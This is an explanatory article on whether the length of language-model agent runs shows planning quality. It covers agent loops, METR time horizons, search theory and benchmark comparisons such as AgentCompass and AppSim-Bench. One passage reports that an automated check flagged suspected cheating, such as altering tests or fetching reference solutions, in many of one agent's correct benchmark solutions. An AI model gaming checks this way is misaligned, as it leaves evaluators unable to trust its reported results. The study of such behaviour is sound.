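# Trajectory length as a signal of planning quality in language-model agents

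## Agent runs, steps and the question of what length shows

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to carry out a task through a series of actions. It might search the web, edit a file, run a command or change a booking, and the result of each action goes back to the model before it picks the next one. Some tasks take two actions and others take hundreds. Researchers and developers often treat the number of actions as a sign of how well the agent plans, but some see a long run as thorough work while others see it as floundering.

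### How an agent runs

Every agent combines a model, which only produces text, with a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The scaffold first builds a prompt from the user's request, general instructions and a list of tools. The model then responds with either a message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it responds with a tool call, the scaffold runs the call, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model responds without a tool call.

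That last reply is the normal ending, and the only one that the agent chooses. It doesn't prove success, since it may just be a question for the user. Runs can also end in an error or at a limit. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets developers cap the number of turns an agent may take or the money it may spend, and warns that without a cap the loop can run long on open-ended requests such as "improve this codebase". A thirty-step run might therefore have ended because the agent had finished, or because a developer had set the limit at thirty.

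An agent's trajectory is the full record of a run, including each action and what the environment returned. In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) liken studying a trajectory to watching a human developer at work, because it shows how the agent approached the problem as well as whether it succeeded. In *AgentCompass*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) describe evaluation software that also records why each run stopped, which is needed to tell those two thirty-step runs apart.

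### One run, several lengths

Anthropic gives a short example in which a user asks an agent to fix the failing tests for one file. In its first reply, the model requests a test run, and three tests fail. In its second, it requests the code file and the test file together. In its third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. Its fourth reply reports the fix in plain text. The length of this run depends on what counts as a step.

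| Unit | What counts as one | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | a request to an outside function | 5 |
| Turn | a model reply, with or without tool calls | 4 |
| Step | a cycle of model output, action and observation | 3 |
| Turn in Bolin's sense | everything from the user's message to the final reply | 1 |

The vocabulary isn't settled, and "turn" has several meanings. Anthropic counts each pass through the loop as a turn, and in GitHub's Copilot documentation, *The agent loop*, each pass is exactly one call to the model. A turn in Bolin's sense can include hundreds of tool calls. In customer-service dialogues, a turn is usually one message to the user. Two papers that both report "12 turns" may therefore describe very different amounts of work.

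Some of the variation in length has little to do with planning. If the model had requested the two files in separate replies, the run would have had five turns and four steps, with the same five tool calls and the same result. Delegation can also hide work. A Claude agent can hand a subtask to a subagent, a second agent that sends back only its final answer. The main agent's record then grows by only a short summary, however long the subagent took.

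Length can also be measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic reports no token count for the test-fixing run, but token totals in general grow faster than the other units, because the scaffold sends the whole conversation back to the model at every call. If the first prompt holds *p* tokens and each cycle adds *a* tokens, then *n* model calls take in *np* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 tokens. With invented values of 5,000 for *p* and 1,000 for *a*, four calls take in 26,000 tokens and forty calls take in 980,000, nearly 38 times as many. Bolin acknowledges that the data Codex sends grows quadratically, but adds that caching, which reuses earlier computation for the unchanged beginning of the prompt, makes the computation needed to run the model grow only linearly. Codex and Claude agents also replace older history with something shorter when the conversation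 gets too big, so a very long run can continue with only a condensed version of its beginning.

### Run length and time horizon

Claims that an agent can handle "day-long tasks" refer to something other than trajectory length. They are often based on the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the time a skilled human needs for tasks at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time.

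For most tasks, METR pays professionals to do them and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the agent on the same tasks and fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task, the agent's estimated chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(α − β log *t*)), where α and β are fitted parameters. The horizon is the *t* at which that chance equals one half, or e^(α/β), and the formula does not include the number of steps the agent takes.

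The time a task takes humans and the length of an agent's run can move in opposite directions. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write code in one go and need to look up less. Adding steps also doesn't by itself make a task long. METR treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. In a January note on the limits of its time-horizon measure, METR (2026) describes time horizon as the amount of continuous human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate, not the time an AI can work independently.

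METR, which added Claude Opus 4.5 to its measurements in December 2025, estimated the model's 50% horizon at around 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. These horizons express task difficulty in human time and don't show how many steps the agent took. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

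### What the steps are for

A count treats all steps alike, and they aren't alike. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel Friday's flight to Lisbon and to refund the ticket. The agent makes seven tool calls, one per step:

1. It searches for the customer's booking and finds the reference number.
2. It reads the fare conditions, which allow a refund.
3. It sends the cancellation request, and the server times out.
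4. It checks whether the cancellation went through anyway. It did not.
5. It sends the request again, and the server accepts it.
6. It opens the booking to confirm the cancellation and the refund.
7. It reads the fare conditions again.

Calls 1 and 5 are necessary, because the system can't cancel a booking without its reference and one request has to succeed. Call 2 is exploration, because it gathers information that the agent lacked and could use. If the ticket had been non-refundable, the agent should have gone back to the customer before cancelling. Calls 4 and 5 are recovery, because they get the agent back on course after an error, and call 5 is the retry that succeeds. Call 6 is verification, because it checks work already done. Call 7 is redundant, because the conditions haven't changed, the agent still has the text, and the customer would have had the same outcome without the call.

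With full knowledge and a working server, the agent would have needed only two calls. Of the five extra calls, two were due to the timeout (the failed request and the check after it), and only call 7 is plainly waste. But this sorting is a little shaky, because the flight would still have been cancelled without call 6, which makes it redundant by the same test as call 7. I think most people wouldn't consider call 6 waste, because it could have revealed a problem.

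Labelling the steps of real runs is harder still, and the action alone isn't enough to determine the label. Mehtiyev and Assunção label coding agents' steps with 13 codes that combine the action with the environment's response, so a clean edit gets a different code from one that causes a syntax error. A further edit to the same file also has its own code, but whether it is sensible recovery or aimless tinkering depends on what the agent learned between the edits.

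### Persistence or repetition

Seven calls could also come from a much worse agent that finds the booking and then sends the same malformed cancellation request six times. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe a similar contrast between two real runs. Two agents with the same scaffold tried to fix a bug in Django, a popular web framework, where the correct fix was a single line. The agent running Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 actions. It browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit, ran several checks and solved the task. The agent running GPT-4 took 36. It found the right file, then edited it repeatedly, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed. One pair of runs proves little about agents in general, and GPT-4 was a much older model, but the pair does show that agents can behave in opposite ways in runs of nearly equal length.

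Some people still take a long run by itself as a sign of persistence and search. *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, the launch announcement for a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, advertises the model's ability to make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help. A page from United Nations University described this as a "qualitative leap" over earlier models that degraded after 30 to 50 steps. Endurance does limit which tasks an agent can complete, since an agent that loses track after 50 actions can't finish a task that needs 200. But it gives no reason to admire a run of 200 calls on a task that needed ten.

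A long run may be a sign of failure, with the agent trying the same thing again because nothing has worked. Chen and colleagues sorted the defective runs of several models by what had gone wrong. Repeated tool calls dominated for Google's Gemini 3.1 and were also prominent for Kimi K2.6, a later model in the family that Moonshot AI had advertised for its long chains of calls. These results are shares of each model's defective runs, so they don't show how often long runs are defective. Mehtiyev and Assunção call the link between longer runs and failure widely reported, but find that it reverses once they control for task difficulty.

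Difficulty matters because the task itself determines much of a run's length. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the average length ranged from about four steps on a scientific-coding benchmark to almost a hundred for one model on a bug-fixing benchmark. A raw step count therefore reflects both the work the task required and how the agent handled it.

### What good planning could mean

The disagreement is partly about the word "planning", which can mean choosing good actions in advance. The airline agent planned well in this sense when it read the fare conditions before cancelling, since a cancellation may be impossible to undo. Such planning shortens runs when the agent already has the information it needs, but can lengthen them when it doesn't, because gathering information takes a step.

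Planning can also mean revising a plan well, and this ability only shows once something has gone wrong. A run in which the server never times out gives no evidence about it. An agent that revises well may also have longer runs than one that gives up at the first error, because it keeps working and makes progress. Bolin shows that Codex has a tool for recording and updating its plan as it works. Each use adds a tool call to the run without carrying out any of the task itself.

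Planning also includes stopping at the right time. The airline agent would have stopped too early if it had told the customer that the flight was cancelled straight after the timeout, and too late if it had kept resending the request to a server that was down for the night. Only the second mistake makes a run long. A step limit makes length even harder to interpret, because we can't tell when an agent that hit the limit would have stopped by itself.

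So the same agent could be good at one of these and bad at another, and you could not tell which from its average run length. Researchers have tried to separate them by building theoretical models, comparing results across benchmarks and between runs on the same task, and labelling individual steps. They have also broken tools or changed step limits in experiments, and asked people to judge the results. These methods hold different things fixed and sometimes lead to opposite conclusions.

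## Theory: why exploring and retrying can take the same number of steps

A simple made-up task illustrates the problem. A file is in one of eight folders, each equally likely. Opening a folder takes one step and shows for certain whether the file is there. A careful searcher never opens the same folder twice, while a forgetful searcher picks one of the eight at random at every step, even if it has already found that folder empty.

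The careful searcher is equally likely to finish on any look from the first to the eighth, so it averages (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 4.5 looks. The forgetful searcher has a 1 in 8 chance at every look, so it averages 8. But a single trajectory gives only one number. If that number is 5, the careful searcher had a 1/8, or 0.125, probability of producing it. The forgetful searcher would have to miss four times and then hit, with probability (7/8)⁴ × 1/8, or about 0.073. A five-look run is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely to come from the careful searcher, which should barely sway someone who had no idea beforehand which searcher it was.

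| Length of the run | Careful searcher | Forgetful searcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 look | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 5 looks | 0.125 | 0.073 |
| 8 looks | 0.125 | 0.049 |
| 9 looks or more | 0 | 0.344 |

Up to eight looks, a longer run is stronger evidence of a careful searcher, because the forgetful searcher's probability of needing exactly that many looks falls as the number rises, while the careful searcher's stays the same. A run of nine or more looks must come from the forgetful searcher, since the careful one never needs more than eight. This cut-off is useful only to someone who knows there are eight folders, and people rarely know the equivalent number for real tasks.

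The list of opened folders is much more informative than the count. A repeated folder shows that the searcher is the forgetful one, because the careful searcher never opens the same folder twice. About 65% of the forgetful searcher's five-look runs contain at least one repeat. If all five folders are different, the run is about 4.9 times as likely to come from the careful searcher as from the forgetful one, compared with 1.7 times based on the count alone.

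Over many runs, we can also tell the two searchers apart without a record of which folders they opened. After each miss, the careful searcher's chance of success on the next look rises, from 1/8 to 1/7 and eventually to 1, while the forgetful searcher's stays at 1/8. Psychologists have used the curve of these chances, called the hazard function, to study how people look for things. Nikolaev, Meghanathan and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Refixation behavior in naturalistic viewing*, trace much of the interest in repeated looks to Horowitz and Wolfe's paper "Visual Search Has No Memory". *Visual search has memory* (2001) answered it with eye tracking. People looked at some items again, but not in the pattern that a memoryless search predicts, and their hazard rose where a memoryless searcher's would stay flat.

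The number of looks alone had been less decisive evidence of how people search. Earlier work had found that the number of looks people need to find a target in visual noise fits an optimal strategy. A group including Chantler and Hunt then found that a memoryless random model also matched people's counts on a difficult search task.

### Equal lengths in real agents

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to running the folder comparison on language-model agents. They listed the places, objects and possible actions that a competent explorer should discover in simulated worlds. Then they let agents explore those worlds without a task for up to 100 steps and measured the share of the list that each agent found. In ScienceWorld, where agents discover scientific rules by experiment, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B found 33.7% of the list in an average of 97.5 steps,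 while Claude Opus 4.5 found 89.3% in an average of 97.8.

The agents' findings affected later performance. Ye and colleagues gave each explorer's notes to the same small model, which then attempted tasks in that world. Opus's notes raised the small model's success rate by 11.7 percentage points, while Llama's lowered it by 2.1. The 100-step cap probably explains why the two lengths match so closely, but length was no better a guide to how much an agent found when runs ended below the cap. In the household simulation ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B took 36.8 steps and found 19.3% of the list, while GPT-4.1 took 24.8 and found 52.3%.

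*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) fixed trajectory length by giving each model a set number of queries to find the highest reward in a hidden structure, such as a tree in which some branches give high rewards early and then level off while others start low and keep rising. On one such tree, GPT-5 reached 58% of the maximum reward with 36 queries and 77% with 60. A simple script that picks the next node at random, with a preference for nodes whose parent gave a high reward, reached 94% with 36. Models tended to commit to a branch early and follow it down. Since the models and the script had the same number of queries, the difference came entirely from which nodes they queried.

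### The cost of hindsight

The shortest path is one look, because someone who knew where the file was would open that folder first. Dividing the shortest length by the actual length gives a score of 1 for a one-look run, 1/2 for two looks and so on. The careful searcher's average score is (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/8)/8, or about 0.34, although it makes no mistakes. The forgetful searcher averages about 0.30. Both would therefore get similarly low scores on a path-length measure like this one (see the section on human judgements and efficiency scores), even though the forgetful searcher needs nearly twice as many looks on average. The scores are close because short runs dominate the average, and both searchers sometimes find the file early by luck.

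The score compares the agent's path with the best path for someone who already knows the answer. A fairer baseline is the best policy available without knowing the answer, where a policy is a rule for choosing the next action from what the agent has learned so far. In the folder task, the best policy is to open the folders in any order without repeats, which takes an average of 4.5 looks.

A good policy can also lead to a long run through bad luck. Suppose an agent is looking for an invoice in eight folders, one of which is called "Invoices". There is a 65% chance that the invoice is in that folder and a 5% chance that it is in each of the other seven. An agent that opens "Invoices" first lowers its average to 2.4 looks. But in the 35% of cases where the invoice is elsewhere, it needs 5 looks on average, slightly more than an agent that ignores the folder names. Someone who saw only those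 cases would conclude that reading the names was a mistake.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, which tests agents on grid maps they see only one cell at a time. The agent has to find certain places and visit them in the right order. When it returns to a known place, a seven-cell path with five unseen cells may be better than a path of five familiar cells, because the detour might reveal something useful. Weighing the two properly would require the full map, which the agent doesn't have. Park and colleagues therefore count only moves that no reasonable strategy would produce, instead of comparing agents with an ideal route.

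### Revisiting and wandering

Hindsight also distorts the idea of a redundant step. Take a five-look run by the careful searcher and remove the four empty folders. The file still turns up, so all four looks seem redundant. Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025), in *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, avoid this by giving credit for ruling things out. They call an exploration systematic if it meets three conditions:

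- **Validity:** every move is one that the problem allows.
- **Effectiveness:** the exploration reaches at least one goal.
- **Necessity:** no part could go without breaking the chain of moves or losing a goal or a dead end.

Opening an empty folder for the first time counts as necessary under this definition, but opening it again doesn't. The definition is awkward because effectiveness depends on the result. If something stopped the careful searcher after four looks, half of its runs would count as unsystematic, even though it searched the same way in all of them.

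Lu and colleagues use the term "state revisitation" for a return to an explored state that brings no new progress. One of their examples comes from the 24 game, in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude Sonnet 3.7 repeatedly tried 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which makes 19. (One solution is 8 × (2 + 13 − 12).) Another model, QwQ-32B, repeated the same loop 90 times until it used up its token allowance.

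The theoretical argument concerns a wanderer that skips parts of the search. The search space is a tree in which every node splits in two and some of the leaves, *d* decisions deep, are correct. At each decision, the wanderer has a probability of 1 − *q* of overlooking one of the two branches and everything beyond it. If there are *m* correct leaves, its chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m, however large its budget. A wanderer can therefore look faultless on shallow problems. With invented values of 0.9 for *q* and 10 for *m*, it is almost certain to succeed at a depth of 5, but its chance of success falls to 77% at 20 and 15% at 40.

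Lu and colleagues asked six reasoning models from early 2025 or before, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to list every distinct ordering of a list with repeated elements. All six found a smaller share of the orderings as the total number grew. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, because other errors in a long output would also lower the share. The steps in this test are also steps in written reasoning, where a model can jump from one attempt to any other, which an agent in an environment often can't do.

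An agent that has to walk through a maze must retrace its steps after a dead end. Even efficient exploration of an unknown network can require crossing a connection twice, so Park and colleagues let the agent enter each cell twice and cross each connection twice within a stretch where it makes no progress. A third visit can count as an error, as can closing a loop or moving away from every useful destination.

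The 13 models tested included GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Across models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained 94.7% of the variation in success. The logarithm of the exploitation error rate explained 0.6%, where exploitation errors are failures to use what the agent had already found. Part of this difference follows from the task, since an agent can't reach a goal without discovering where it is. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, so wandering isn't a fixed trait of language models. In the second half of their runs, though, Gemini explored more unseen cells on its way to the goal, while Opus tended to head straight there.

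Some of the wandering seems to come from poor record-keeping. Park and colleagues gave the agent a running summary of visited cells, reachable unvisited cells and places that were ready to use, all of which it could have worked out from the conversation so far. With the summary, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, and the average length of its successful runs fell from 92.5 steps to 66.1.

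### When repeating is rational

Retrying makes sense only if something could be different the next time. If a booking server drops requests at random and each attempt has a 70% chance of getting through, resending is the right response to a failure, and the agent needs 1/0.7, or about 1.4, attempts on average. A request with a missing booking reference fails every time, so resending it unchanged is pointless. Two agents could each take three calls to succeed, one by resending a valid request to the unreliable server and the other by correcting a different mistake after each error.

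The agent may not know which kind of fault it has met. Suppose that, before the first attempt, the unreliable server and the permanently bad request seem equally likely. After one failure, there is a 23% chance that the server is to blame and a 16% chance that an identical retry will work. The chance that a retry will work falls to 6% after a second failure and to under 2% after a third. One retry may therefore well be worthwhile, but a fifth almost never is. If an error message names the missing field, the agent should stop retrying at once.

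*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why agents that run on small models repeat a call they have just seen fail. Its test pauses a run right after a failed call and gives the model the error message. The failures are all mistakes typical of small models, such as a missing argument, a tool name in the plural or a date in everyday format, and the same call would fail again if repeated. Every model faces the same failures, because larger models' own mistakes would be rarer and harder.

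Training can make pointless repetition more or less common. Ye and colleagues trained one agent only to complete tasks and rewarded another for exploring as well. In failed runs, the repeated-action rate was 63.4% for the task-only agent and 24.9% for the other. The task-only agent never recovered from an error, while the other recovered 20.1% of the time.

Repeating an action that worked can also be rational if its result is unreliable. In the "Invoices" example, if each look into the right folder misses the file one time in five, then after one unsuccessful look "Invoices" still has a 27% chance of containing the file. Every other folder has about a 10% chance, so the agent should look in "Invoices" again. In the original task, opening a folder twice was proof of forgetfulness only because one look was conclusive.

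Human eyes seem to work this way. Nikolaev and colleagues report that 10–40% of fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot) are returns to places already seen. They also report that one function of these returns is to repair a first look that ended too soon. In *Visual search has memory*, many of the repeated looks went to the target, which suggests people remembered which items they had not properly identified.

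Agents often misjudge how much to repeat. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget of simulated laboratory measurements with noisy results. A high reading could mean a good candidate or a lucky draw, so each agent had to divide its budget between testing new candidates and re-testing promising ones. Three models used most of their budget on re-testing. On an artificial set of candidates, one model instead trusted single readings. On that set, every model made a worse final choice than a basic script. The three models that re-tested heavily were short of new candidates worth trying, and they re-tested less when given a list of untried ones. All the agents had the same number of measurements, and the number of repeats alone would not have shown which agents were repeating too much.

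### Splitting lost reward in two

If an agent does badly, it may have failed to find something or failed to use what it found. Grams, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation*, separate the two by calculating what a perfect player could earn with only the information that the agent has gathered. They call this optimal exploitation. Let *R\** be the highest possible return, *R*ₒ the return under optimal exploitation and *R* the agent's actual return. Then:

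- the exploration gap is *R\** − *R*ₒ, the reward lost because the agent lacks information;
- the exploitation gap is *R*ₒ − *R*, the reward lost because the agent did not make the most of the information it had.

The two gaps add up to *R\** − *R*, the total lost reward, or regret. In an example based on one in the paper, the highest possible return is 15. An agent keeps to a route it knows and earns 9, the most its knowledge allows, so its entire regret of 6 is exploration gap. In the next round it tries an unfamiliar route and earns only 3, but a perfect player with the agent's new knowledge could earn 12. The agent's regret has doubled to 12, while its exploration gap has halved to 3. The other 9 is reward the agent gave up to explore.

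Grams and colleagues tested models from 2024 in mazes and grids of rooms with prizes of different values, and told them to gather information. By the last round in the grids, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar total regret, at 0.43 and 0.38 of the maximum return. Almost all of o1-mini's regret was exploitation gap (0.38, against an exploration gap of 0.06), while most of Claude's was exploration gap (0.29, against an exploitation gap of 0.09). On average, o1-mini had seen 88% of the rooms and Claude 58%. This means o1-mini had followed the instruction better, which can't be seen from total regret alone.

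The same experiment shows that counting repeated moves can be misleading. Between 86% and 95% of the models' recorded moves were redundant, compared with 89% for an agent that moved at random. Each round started from the same room, so even a good explorer had to repeat many moves. o1-mini explored the most, but its rate was still 86%, only slightly below the random agent's.

The exploration gap still has a hindsight problem, because it compares the agent's result with what someone with full knowledge could achieve. A careful searcher that stops after three of the eight folders misses the file five times out of eight. In those runs, the exploration gap accounts for the entire loss, although the searcher did nothing wrong. The method also needs a perfect player for comparison, which researchers can compute for a small map but not for a request to improve a codebase.

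*Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025) tested exploring and exploiting separately on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average payoffs. At exploiting, which means picking the best option from past results, every model did worse than a simple linear regression. The models were more useful for exploring when there were many options with meaningful descriptions, because they could suggest good candidates to try.

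### Plan length and search effort

Classical planning is the branch of AI that computes a sequence of actions from a full description of the starting point, the possible actions and the goal. It distinguishes plan length, the number of actions in the finished plan, from search effort, the work of finding that plan. Researchers often measure search effort by the number of states the planner examined. When all actions count equally, the standard search algorithm A* ranks partial plans by the number of actions so far plus an estimate of the number remaining. If the estimate is never too high, A* returns a shortest possible plan. A better estimate usually means that the planner examines fewer states, but it can't make the plan any shorter.

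In Lu and colleagues' tree, the plan for reaching a correct leaf ten decisions deep is ten moves long. They assume a search budget of more than *d* × 2^*d* moves, where *d* is the depth. At depth ten, that is more than 10,240 moves, about a thousand times the length of the plan, so the plan's length is a poor estimate of how long the search may take.

A language-model agent's trajectory often includes both the plan and the search for it, because the agent often searches by acting. In a five-look run of the folder task, the last look is the plan and the other four are search. But an agent can also search in its reasoning, considering and rejecting options before it calls a tool. The trajectory then contains little more than the plan, and the search effort appears in the token count instead. So a ten-step run may follow a long search or none at all.

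Searching in thought is better for actions that the agent can't undo, such as cancelling a ticket, but the agent can't work out by thought alone which of eight identical folders holds the file.

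## Comparing models by step count and success rate on tool-use benchmarks

A simple way to test whether short runs indicate good planning is to give several models the same tasks and correlate average trajectory length with success rate across models. The correlation coefficient is −1 if success rate falls in a perfectly straight line as length increases, +1 if it rises in one, and 0 if there is no linear relation. On benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, it ranges from almost −1 to above +0.8.

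### Seven models on eight benchmarks

*AgentCompass* makes it possible to see how much the answer depends on the benchmark, because the same seven models attempted all eight. Its published averages give these correlations between steps and score:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Average steps, by model | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Multilingual | fixing software bugs | 19 to 100 | −0.76 |
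| DeepSearchQA | web research | 10 to 27 | −0.64 |
| τ³-bench | customer service | 18 to 48 | −0.39 |
| SWE-bench Pro | larger software changes | 30 to 76 | −0.22 |
| SkillsBench | office and technical work | 21 to 43 | −0.21 |
| SciCode | scientific programming | 4.0 to 4.3 | −0.05 |
| FrontierScience | research questions | 2 to 11 | +0.29 |
| PinchBench | everyday assistant work | 4 to 7 | +0.68 |

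The strongest negative and positive correlations between step count and success each depend on one model. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged almost 100 steps and scored 44%, 21 points below the next-lowest model. Without it, the correlation shrinks from −0.76 to −0.23. On PinchBench, GPT-5.5 had both the longest runs and the highest score, and without it the correlation falls from +0.68 to +0.23. PinchBench has only 23 tasks, and all seven models scored between 87% and 92%, so there was little difference in success for step count to explain.

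Models can also differ widely in ways that a single coefficient doesn't show. On SWE-bench Pro, Gemini and GLM-5.2, an open model, had the longest runs, averaging 76 and 68 steps. Gemini had the lowest score, 39%, and GLM-5.2 had the highest, 79%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 66% with only 30 steps.

Some of GLM-5.2's lead may come from cheating, though. An automated check flagged suspected cheating, such as changing the tests or fetching the reference solution, in 39% of its correct solutions, compared with 10% of Claude's. The check flags such behaviour even without evidence that it affected the result, so it is unclear how much of the score to discount.

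Claude Opus 4.8 had the shortest runs on six of the eight benchmarks but the top score on only one of those six, SkillsBench. On FrontierScience, where the agent can search the web, Claude averaged 1.7 steps, which left little room for searching, and scored 37%. GLM-5.2 averaged 9.4 steps and scored 57%. Claude may have stopped too early, but more steps did not always mean a higher score, since Gemini averaged 9.0 and scored 25%.

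Some of the differences in trajectory length come from how the test was set up. On τ³-bench, the model being tested also played the customer. Gemini averaged 48 steps, against 18 to 22 for the other models, but its conversations were between two copies of Gemini, and either copy could have made them longer.

The relationship between trajectory length and score also depends on whether length is measured in steps or tokens. On the coding benchmarks, scores generally rose with the number of tokens a model wrote but tended to fall with the number of steps it took. Step counts don't include the reasoning a model does between actions.

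### Phone agents that run out of steps

A larger comparison in *AppSim-Bench* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) better supports the negative correlation. It tested 19 agents on 557 tasks, such as sending a message or ordering a product, in 17 simulated phone apps. The agents tapped, swiped and typed, with a limit of 50 steps. Agents with higher success rates took fewer actions on average, with a correlation of −0.67. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 50% of tasks and averaged 14.0 actions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded on 23% and averaged 31.6.

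Much of this pattern comes from runs that reached the step limit. About 19% of all runs (2,036) did, and only 0.44% of those succeeded. In 83% of the runs that reached the limit, the agent repeated the same action at least three times in a row, and in 66% at least five times. Feng and colleagues caution that some repetition may be valid, since the screen can change between two identical actions. An agent swiping down a long list is one example. But so few of these runs succeeded that most of the agents were probably stuck.

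Runs that reach the action limit can dominate an average. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 29.8 actions and GPT-5.5 averaged 15.0, but Sonnet reached the limit 253 times and GPT-5.5 only 45 times. If each of those runs counts as 50 actions, the remaining runs averaged about 13 actions for Sonnet and 12 for GPT-5.5. The same calculation for all 19 agents weakens the correlation between length and success from −0.67 to about −0.12.

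So the less successful agents got stuck more often, but did not generally take longer in the runs they ended themselves. Getting stuck bears on planning, because an agent that revises its plans well would try something else or give up. But the number of runs that reach the limit measures getting stuck more directly than average length does, and correlates slightly more strongly with success, at −0.71.

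A low average number of actions is also weak evidence of skill. GPT-5.4 averaged 10.9 actions and succeeded on 29% of tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 10.7 and succeeded on 50%. Doubao-Seed-1.8 had the lowest average, 9.7 actions, and succeeded on 32%.

### Overcalling on MCP benchmarks

Several benchmarks from 2025 test agents on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of related tools, such as tools for searching a database or managing files. These benchmarks test older models than *AgentCompass* does, but more of them.

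In *MCPMark*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 127 tasks in five environments, including GitHub and the note-taking service Notion, with a limit of 100 turns per run. GPT-5 had the highest success rate, 52.6%, and averaged 14.7 turns. Kimi K2 averaged the most turns, 27.0, and succeeded on 21.9% of tasks. Wu and colleagues describe it as often "overcalling", going past 30 turns with diminishing success, and say it may have been stuck in a loop. They conclude that the stronger models do well because they choose their actions carefully and explore selectively, not because they try more things.

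Across all 20 models, average turns and success rate have a weak positive correlation of about +0.37, so that description may fit GPT-5 and Kimi K2 but fits the full set poorly. The open model gpt-oss-120b had the shortest runs, at 5.4 turns, and succeeded on only 4.7% of tasks. GPT-4.1 averaged 9.9 turns and succeeded on 8.1%. Kimi K2, despite its overcalling, was slightly above the average success rate of 18.9%. The best open model, Qwen3-Coder-Plus, averaged 23.8 turns.

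How the models failed helps explain this. Kimi K2 often hit the turn limit, but in more than 80% of its failures the run ended normally with a wrong result. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash more often abandoned a task or stopped before finishing it. Giving up early shortens an agent's trajectory without making the agent efficient.

GPT-5 took a modest number of turns but wrote about 21,900 tokens per task, compared with 5,000 for Kimi K2, so it may have considered and rejected options in its reasoning that Kimi K2 tried out with tools. But more reasoning didn't guarantee success, since the much smaller GPT-5 nano wrote about 23,800 tokens per task and succeeded on 6.3% of tasks.

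### How many calls fit in a round

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 104 tasks, such as planning a week of hiking from live park, map and weather data. An agent could work for up to 20 rounds and make several tool calls in each. The smallest Llama model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 155.6 calls per task and had the lowest score, 0.428 out of 1. OpenAI's o3 averaged 28.3 calls and scored 0.715, and Qwen3-235B averaged 16.4 and scored 0.678.

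GPT-5 had the highest score, 0.749, and made 78.9 calls, more than any model except the small Llama and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The correlation between calls and score is −0.53 across all 20 models, but only about −0.3 without the small Llama. The benchmark is therefore good evidence that the small Llama's 155 calls were too many, but much weaker evidence that 28 calls show better planning than 79.

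Agents can rank differently by rounds than by calls. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both averaged 9.2 rounds, but GPT-5 made almost twice as many calls. Mistral Small made more calls than GPT-4o mini (67.0 against 60.6) in fewer than half as many rounds. Calls in the same round run together, so an agent can't use the result of one to choose the next. Ten calls in one round could be a well-planned batch of independent searches or ten guesses, and we can't tell which from either count.

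The score itself also includes efficiency. A language model, o4-mini, judged each run on several criteria, one of which was whether the agent avoided redundant work and ran calls in parallel. It was also told how many rounds the agent had taken. Wang and colleagues therefore measured something closer to "a good result, obtained efficiently" than plain success, and a negative correlation with length is partly built into that. (The section on human judgements and efficiency scores discusses such measures.)

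### When more tool use goes with success

In *LiveMCPBench* (Mo, Chen and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, models that took more steps tended to succeed more often. The benchmark's 95 everyday tasks came with 527 tools, too many to list in the prompt, so the agent had to search for suitable ones and got five candidates per search. Among 12 models, the correlation between average steps and success was about +0.82. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 20.1 steps and succeeded on 79% of tasks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 8.1 steps and succeeded on 41%. The correlation is still about +0.67 without the two Claude models, which had by far the highest success rates.

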